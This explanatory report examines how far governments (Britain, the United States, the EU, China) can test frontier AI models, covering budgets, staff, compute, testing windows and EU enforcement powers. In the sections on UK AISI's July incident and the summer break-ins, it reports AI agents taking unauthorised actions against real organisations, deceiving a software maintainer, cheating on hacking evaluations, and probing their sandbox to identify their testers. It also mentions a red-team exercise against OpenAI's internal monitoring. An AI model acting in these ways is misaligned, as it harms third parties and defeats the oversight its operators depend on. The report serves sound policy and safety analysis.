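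OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early coverage, including Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership, and OpenAI responded the next day.

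ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a thorough investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what they had done.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI hadn't explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three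 for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have shared something that OpenAI's rules didn't allow. OpenAI could also have applied a vague rule harshly to people who had become inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Korbak's account also covers only his own dismissal, so it doesn't establish that communication with METR was the reason for the other two.

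The dismissals could weaken outside testing whichever account is right. An employee who isn't sure what they can tell an evaluator, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, will probably say less. In their letter, the researchers similarly feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside.

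OpenAI and METR still did some work together. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several new vulnerabilities.

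## Which governments can test frontier models, and with what resources?

Britain has the largest government team known to test frontier models, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The United States, home to most of the companies that build those models, gives its testing centre $10 million a year. The European Union has legal powers that neither country has, but it's unclear how many of its staff can test a model. Staff numbers and budgets for most other governments are unknown.

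| Body | Staff and money | Computing | Access to models | Secure facilities | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (June 2026) | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | Priority use of public supercomputers | Before release, if the developer agrees | Strict limits on which staff see what; sites unknown | No direct regulatory powers |
| CAISSI, United States (November 2026) | Staff unknown; $10 million a year | Unknown | Before release, if the developer agrees | Unknown | No direct regulatory powers |
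| EU AI Office (late 2025) | 125 staff of all kinds; budget unknown | No clear plan | Developers' own test reports; access before release unknown | Unknown | Can investigate and fine developers |
| Institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France, India and Kenya (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" doesn't mean zero. Some of these governments may publish budgets, and all of them have reason to keep quiet about secure facilities.

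### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release and briefs ministers and allied governments on the results.

The £66 million also pays for a lot besides testing. UK AISI researches how to keep AI systems under control, how they might influence people's views, and how society could cope better with widespread AI. It is also helping to provide more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. The share of the money and staff that goes to testing is unknown, but UK AISI has roughly four times as many technical staff as METR, the best-documented private evaluator.

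UK AISI also has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The programme serves other researchers too, so its total value is a poor guide to how much computing UK AISI uses. Public supercomputers help mainly with open-weight models, which testers can run themselves. A closed model normally runs on its developer's machines, so the tester needs the developer to supply enough tokens.

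UK AISI's leaders come from intelligence, politics and the AI companies. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser and used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. These backgrounds help UK AISI handle secrets and get officials to listen, but they also create the kind of ties to developers that critics object to at METR.

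UK AISI has published a lot of work. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that the American centre found.

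That comparison could be unfair to the Americans, since developers decide what goes into a system card and some American findings may be classified. But OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra also named UK AISI as a tester and didn't name the American centre.

### The American centre

The American centre has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department created it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the renamed centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence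 (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

CAISI has changed directors even faster. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official indicated the appointment had always been interim, so the resignation may be less dramatic than it looks.

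Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, NIST, then became acting director as well. In July, Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. They hadn't done so by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI has had better access to models than one would expect from its budget. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That month it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. The Commerce Department then removed the details from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The deletion makes the agreements harder for outsiders to follow, though it doesn't show that they ended.

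When one government agency has access to a model, others may not. According to the think tank IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and other essential systems, still didn't have access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

### What $10 million buys

The $10 million is about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST, and less than a fifth of NIST's $55 million for AI research and measurement. These figures come from a letter in which members of the House of Representatives asked for more money (ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)). By IFP's count, a loan from a government modernisation fund brought the total to about $15 million in the 2026 financial year.

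IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. Testing frontier models would be only part of their work, which NIST says also includes standards for AI agents, guidance on statistics, and evaluations for federal agencies that are buying AI.

IFP estimated the cost of two larger versions of the centre. For $26 million a year, the centre could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. For $84 million, it could do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, including much more frequent testing, work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects, and a leading role in international standards.

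IFP is campaigning for a bigger centre, but its estimate for computing may be too low. It sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or a little under $6 million in the $84 million version. If tests need tens of millions of tokens per attempt, as UK AISI's hacking tests do, that money could run out quickly unless developers provide the tokens free.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because testing a model costs about the same whoever does it, and a larger government doesn't need proportionally more testers.

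The administration seems to accept that the centre needs more money. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for it for the 2027 financial year, close to the cheaper of IFP's two versions. It prepared that request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, whose hacking abilities led the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to call an urgent meeting with bank chiefs.

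### Closer to the White House

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the testing for hacking ability to other parts of the government. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA are to run a classified process to measure how well models can hack, and to decide which models are capable enough to need it. The head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

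A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The pause was only partial at first. In July, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). They found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting offensive hacking. But Khanna complained in August that the centre no longer published results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had directed it to study both. By November, ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

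The centre's reporting line changed in the autumn. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to the news website The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had been reporting informally to a White House office. CAISSI is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

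The White House argues that coordination with Commerce went badly and that the centre's leaders should be closer to where the government makes AI decisions. Trump had just set up a "Super Intelligence Force", announced after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)), and had named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as AI czar. Supporters of the move say it could also bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

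Some test results should arguably stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power company's network would help attackers. Several federal officials have questioned whether the government should have unreleased models at all, because foreign spies might try to steal them.

Critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's findings, or soften them to please the AI companies. People in both parties share this concern. In *CAISI Letter*, the Republican senator Budd (2026) praises the NSA's expertise but asks Kratsios and Cairncross to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd argues that published results help American researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that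 Congress give the centre a basis in law and more money, partly to protect its work from political turnover.

A testing body can be close to the centre of power and still be trustworthy. UK AISI's chief technology officer is the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its interim director is a former intelligence official, yet it publishes a lot. America's car-safety regulator is also part of the executive branch, and it publishes its crash-test data.

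The halt in publication is a bigger problem, because without reports nobody outside can tell whether political pressure has changed the findings.

There is no public evidence so far that it has. The government could also keep the new reporting line but drop the halt by classifying the dangerous details and publishing a summary of the rest.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so testing is only one of its jobs. It had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The staff include lawyers, economists and policy analysts and work across six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone, and 200 to implement the whole Act.

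Gardhouse and colleagues compare the office with METR, which needs about 30 people to study mainly one kind of risk, from AI agents. The comparison is a little harsh because METR invents new tests, while a regulator can review the reports that developers have to send it and pay others to do some of the testing.

Computing power is a more basic problem. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the office would get enough of it. Renting it from a commercial cloud company could be risky because the tests may involve sensitive data and powerful models. The office could therefore have the legal right to examine a model but no safe place to run the tests.

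### The smaller institutes

Much less is known about the other eight institutes in the table. Qiao and colleagues describe what some of their governments have done, but none of it shows that a government employs people who could test an unreleased model. Japan has a law to promote AI and guidelines for businesses, South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, and Singapore has run a programme for trying out evaluations of generative AI since 2023. France is subject to the EU's AI Act.

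Membership of the International Network doesn't show that a government can test frontier models, because a country can contribute languages or local knowledge to a joint test without being able to run a full evaluation alone.

### China's testing bodies

China is the only country whose developers come close to the American ones, and several Chinese bodies work on testing:

- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) maintains a safety benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench.
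- The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published the second version of a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2026, together with the organisation Concordia AI.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology publishes research on AI safety governance.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has issued rules on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and AI agents. Regulators therefore have some authority over Chinese developers, but the staff and budgets of the testing bodies are unknown.

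It is unclear whether Beijing-AISI has access to models before release. Developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax contributed to the same report as Beijing-AISI, which shows that they are in contact with it but not that they give it unreleased models.

After release, both Chinese and foreign testers have much easier access, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. AISI has tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on specific hacking skills and on long attacks against simulated networks. It chose them as contenders for the best open-weight model at hacking. The American centre has also published evaluations of DeepSeek's models. The British and American governments may therefore be able to examine a Chinese model more closely than an American one, whose weights they can't download.

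### A comparison of 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, is the broadest attempt to compare how well countries are prepared for frontier AI. It covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), but not Kenya.

Qiao and colleagues asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute, and used the answers to grade it from S (the best) to D on 22 indicators. Each grade depends on meeting set conditions rather than adding up points. For an S on laws and policies, for example, a country needs binding AI laws, rules for general-purpose models and for AI-generated content, a national strategy, ethical principles, and at least one decision against a specific AI product. They treat an S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

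| What a country has stable arrangements for | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and compliance reviews | More than 40% |
| Red-teaming, system tests and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controls on deployment | About a fifth |

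Governments have evidently found it easier to write standards than to build teams that can test frontier models. Qiao and colleagues say progress on research and red-teaming has been uneven because this work needs specialists, tools and steady investment.

The grades are a weak measure of what a government itself can do. They count the work of companies and universities as well as the state, so a developer's published red-teaming can improve its country's grade. EU laws count for France, Germany and Italy, whether or not those countries have their own testers. The researchers also relied on public information up to 31 August 2026 and recorded a "no" when they found no evidence, which lowers the grades of secretive governments.

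The World Internet Conference published the report. Zeng works at Beijing-AISI, Qiao at Renmin University in Beijing and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge. The people who wrote the text came from Chinese institutions, including Beijing-AISI, so some of them were judging a system they belong to, but they limited the scope for favouritism by publishing their criteria and by not ranking countries or giving them overall scores.

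They also advocate that countries make their test results comparable, check whether companies keep their safety promises, and share incident reports. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment.

### Does testing capacity follow model development?

The contrast between Britain and the United States suggests that having leading AI developers does not automatically lead a government to spend more on testing. The United States has the most leading developers, far more than Britain, but spends about an eighth as much on its public testing centre. Political choices seem to explain a lot of this difference. British governments have given UK AISI steady funding and direct access to the Prime Minister, while the American centre has lost two directors in a year.

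Britain isn't a complete outsider, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and UK AISI has recruited leaders from DeepMind and OpenAI. The $10 million leaves out whatever the NSA and other American agencies spend on testing. If the classified programme is large, the United States may have more testing capacity than Britain, but the public can't see it.

The rest of the table doesn't settle the question. The EU AI Office fits the British pattern, with a sizeable staff in a region with few frontier developers, but it is that size because of its work as a regulator, and many of its staff don't test models. China would be the most useful comparison because it is the other leading builder of models, but its figures are unknown, as are those of the eight smaller institutes.

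In the 24-country comparison, just under 40% of the countries, which would be nine, have stable arrangements for red-teaming. At least seven of those are countries other than the United States and China, the leaders in building models, though some may owe their grade to companies or to EU law. High-income countries were also better prepared overall, which suggests that wealth matters as well as having developers at home.

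A government that is willing to fund a strong testing team can build one without having a leading AI industry. The team still needs models to test, and even UK AISI depends on a few companies, most of them American, for access to closed models.

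## Why does the capacity gather in so few places?

One round of UK AISI's narrow hacking tests costs roughly $3,500 in computing per model, less than a senior technical employee there earns in two weeks. The price of computing alone therefore can't explain why so few organisations test frontier models. Testers also need specialists whom the AI companies want to hire, enough time with an unreleased model, test material that can itself be dangerous, and somewhere safe to run the tests.

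### Computing power

The $3,500 is an estimate from published figures. One round takes 355 attempts, and UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, even with a limit of 50 million tokens.

For that study, UK AISI and the security lab Irregular each ran models on some of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets than testers normally allow. UK AISI's limit was 50 million tokens and Irregular's was 1,000 turns. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so software replaced the older parts of the record with a summary so that it could continue. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget and solved some tasks for the first time. Older models gained less.

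In UK AISI's tests, success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If raising the budget from 10 million to 20 million tokens solves a few more tasks, solving the next few takes 40 million, and the few after that take 80 million.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested models on five non-hacking benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in half of them it received feedback on whether its answers were right. On the software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

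Tests run on a small budget are misleading because the number of tokens an AI agent needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. UK AISI found that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions, though it has checked this only for hacking and software. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including serious attacks on real networks.

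Testing with a small token budget also understates how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A government that relied on tests with the smaller budget would think it had more time to prepare than it did.

Costs could climb quickly as tests get longer. If the most expensive attempts in the March study used all their tokens, they cost a little under $1.20 per million tokens. At that price, 355 attempts at week-long tasks, with a billion tokens each, would cost over $400,000 per model, or about 4% of the American centre's annual budget. Token prices are falling, but testers have to repeat the work on new versions of a model, and the latest models kept improving as their budgets rose past 100 million tokens.

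Testers can save some of this by stopping early. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that tracks the range in which a model's true score probably lies. It ends a set of runs once that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the tool requires more data, since the test may be meant to detect even a single success at something dangerous.

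But optstop saves money by cutting repeated attempts, and the long hacking tests have only five attempts per task. optstop also can't shorten an attempt that needs 50 million tokens. UK AISI accepts that there is less to save when a test has few attempts, although dropping even a few very expensive runs helps.

### Staff

Gardhouse and colleagues compared what different employers pay technical staff, in US dollars and before any shares in the company:

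| Employer | Base pay for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The lowest salary at UK AISI is higher than the highest at the EU AI Office, and the lowest at METR is higher than the highest at UK AISI. The real gaps are a little smaller than they look because EU staff pay very little tax and METR competes with employers in the San Francisco area, where pay and living costs are high. The company figures come partly from employees' reports on salary websites, so they are less certain than the official pay scales.

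The EU AI Office has had trouble filling important jobs. In September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the safety unit still had no head. The office also had no lead scientific adviser, the person meant to evaluate general-purpose models, nine months after applications closed. Besides pay, Gardhouse and colleagues blame slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance the number of staff from each member state.

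DG CONNECT (2026), the European Commission department that includes the AI Office, expects to offer about 40 contract jobs at the AI Office during 2027. The jobs are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so the number of new testers will probably be well below 40.

UK AISI also pays less than the private sector, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government. The work may be part of the attraction, since very few employers outside the AI companies can offer unreleased models to test.

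If so, a government that starts late has a problem that higher pay won't fully solve. Twelve testers at the top of UK AISI's range would cost about $2.1 million a year in salaries, which most governments could afford. Finding twelve is harder, because the whole field has a few hundred people and the best candidates may not want to join a team without access to new models. Developers have little reason to give early access to a team without experienced testers.

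### Time

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with a model before release, instead of the weeks they used to get. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer limited how fast they could send requests, so they hit the cap before they could run large or thorough tests.

These limits matter most for the long tests that reveal the most. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. To finish UK AISI's 355 hacking attempts in that time, a tester would need about 68,000 tokens a second without a break if each attempt used its full budget. Most attempts end sooner, but even a tenth of that rate would be a lot for a shared connection. A tester also cannot speed up a long attempt by running its steps in parallel, because the model has to see the result of each step before it chooses the next.

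Short testing windows favour organisations that have already built their tests. A new team that receives a model on Monday and has to report by Friday can only use its existing tests or borrow someone else's.

Even the established teams have to keep building new tests, because models become able to beat the old ones. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network UK AISI had made, in the network's first round of use. Such a test still shows that a model is dangerous, but once several models can complete it, it is much less useful for telling which is the most capable.

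Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, thinks outside testing should happen during training, not just before release, because a misaligned model could already do harm in training or in the company's internal tests. Earlier testing would also give evaluators more time. However, developers would have to let outsiders see unfinished models, which they guard even more closely than finished ones.

### Dangerous test material

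To find out whether a model can discover a serious flaw in real software, a tester ideally needs a flaw that nobody has published. The model may reproduce a published flaw from its training data instead of discovering it.

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark built on such flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about flaws on the market where hackers sell it. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

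A test with just 20 of these flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or up to a fifth of the American centre's annual budget. Each flaw would also stop being useful for testing once the software's maker learned of it and fixed it, because later models could read about it. If the tester keeps quiet to protect the test, everyone who uses the software stays exposed. States that already collect such flaws for spying have a head start over universities and small safety institutes, which would have to start from nothing.

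One frontier AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the tester a lot of money, but it would also let the model attack other people's systems. That same month, UK AISI found out how badly a hacking test can go when the model has an open internet connection.

### A safe place to run the tests

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing seven models on a single hacking challenge, which it ran 122 times in all. To measure the models' full ability, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

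In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI hasn't found any real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they didn't break out of their test environment when they used it for other things. Nobody had told them not to. UK AISI had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed.

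UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. A smaller institute without its own security team might have learned of the attack only when a victim complained.

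UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, about two months after the incident, it announced in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. By then it had made three changes:

- It had tightened the controls on internet access.
- It had introduced monitoring that follows a test in real time.
- It had reassessed the design of its tests and the environments they run in.

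Several of the institute's teams worked on these changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency. UK AISI calls the work only the first phase. A government team with over 100 technical staff needed two months and specialist help to repair its testing environment, so a new institute should expect to take much longer to build one.

A new institute can learn from others' mistakes. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to give the agent login details that expire quickly, and to practise shutting everything down. It also cautions against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. Most of these precautions need little special equipment, but they need security engineers, who are also in demand at AI companies.

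### What AI can automate

Some tests are already becoming much cheaper. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical method to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The method estimates what each question reveals about a model, so a tester can choose the most useful next question based on the answers so far. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions were enough, which cut the cost by 97–99%.

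Almost any government could afford a ten-question test, but the researchers needed answers from many models to choose the questions so well. New tests for dangerous abilities often have no earlier answers to draw on, as UK AISI points out, and only a few organisations can run these tests.

Computing gets cheaper too, though this helps most with tests of a fixed length. Falling token prices make last year's test cheaper to run, but they may not make it cheaper to test the newest models, because those models can use much larger budgets and take on much longer tasks.

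AI can also do part of the specialists' work. After the July incident, UK AISI used software to scan the records of all its runs, and experts then analysed them by hand. It has since released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide what to examine more closely. Smaller teams can use it too, but they will still need people with good judgement, because a high score can be misleading. In July, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

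Automated checks are also better at finding mistakes than at flagging questionable decisions. Early that month, UK AISI's engineers had used frontier models to look for configuration errors in the institute's own research platform. The incident three weeks later was partly due to an internet connection that staff had opened deliberately, and a search for errors could easily have missed the connection.

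Unpublished flaws may become cheaper, since a tester with a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra might be able to find flaws itself instead of buying them. But the developer's filters would block much of that search. UK AISI can switch the filters off because developers treat it as a trusted partner. A new evaluator would have to earn the same trust before it could automate the search.

Safe facilities, by contrast, are likely to become more expensive as models improve. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment and took precautions to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute and one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A stronger model could presumably learn more and make more use of what it learned.

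Automation does little to improve outside testers' access to models. It lets a team start testing within minutes of receiving a model, but the developer still sets the rate limit and the deadline, and can stop the testing. In the summer of 2026, after Claude models broke into live systems during tests, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for about a month and then resumed them with stricter safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). During that month, more staff or computing power wouldn't have helped an outside team test how well Anthropic's next model could hack.

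## Can a government insist on testing a model?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power, at least on paper, to order a developer to open a general-purpose model for testing and to fine it for refusing. Britain and the United States test unreleased models only with developers' agreement. That arrangement ran into trouble in 2026, when the US government began to limit foreigners' access to the newest American models.

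| | Can the state demand access to a model? | Must a developer bring in outside testers? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market | Companies that signed the code of practice have promised to, with exceptions |
| California | No | No, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| United States (federal) | No, testing rests on agreements | No |
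| Britain | No, testing rests on agreements | No |

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. For the first year, though, the Commission couldn't investigate providers, order them to fix a problem or fine them, as Soares explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

The European Commission's AI Office can now request documents, get access to a model for testing, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the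 EU, wherever it is based, and refusing a request for information is enough for a fine.

The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of the testing power, lets the office test a model on only two grounds. The first is to check whether the provider is following the Act, if documents haven't settled the question. The second is to investigate a "systemic" risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, especially after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. In either case, the office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and it must give the provider its reasons and a deadline.

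The Act itself mentions access through an API (the connection that lets software send requests to a model) and access to source code, but goes into little more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added the detail in July. The Commission can demand:

- the model's weights, and access to the computers that host it
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test
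- every kind of access that the provider's own employees have
- a minimum speed and capacity for the connection
- an end to any logging that would show the provider what the testers did.

These powers would solve several problems with voluntary access. Testers who share a slow connection to an unreleased model can only ask the developer for a better one, but the Commission can set the speed in its order. It can also require white-box access to a closed model. Access to the provider's computers might make up for some of the office's shortage of computing power, though the office would still need people who could design and run the tests.

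The Commission can appoint outside experts for this. When judging their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but many of the most experienced evaluators work with developers, so a strict reading of these criteria would shrink an already small pool of experts.

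In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. It must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so people may already be using it while the office is still collecting documents.

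The EU amended the Act in 2026 with a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not change the testing power. The package postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### How the EU has used its powers so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than thirty providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had skipped the office's voluntary talks.

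In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews linked them to two incidents from the summer: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also reported that the office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. It's unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

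Insufficient documents are one of the two grounds for testing a model under Article 92, so the office may be working towards a test. But it has said that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers only if those fail. The Commission has sounded tougher in public. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

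Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. One difficulty is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Both incidents happened during testing. If the exclusion applies, the EU's power to test would be weakest before release, when testing could prevent the most harm.

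### The code of practice

The AI Act requires the providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out how. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

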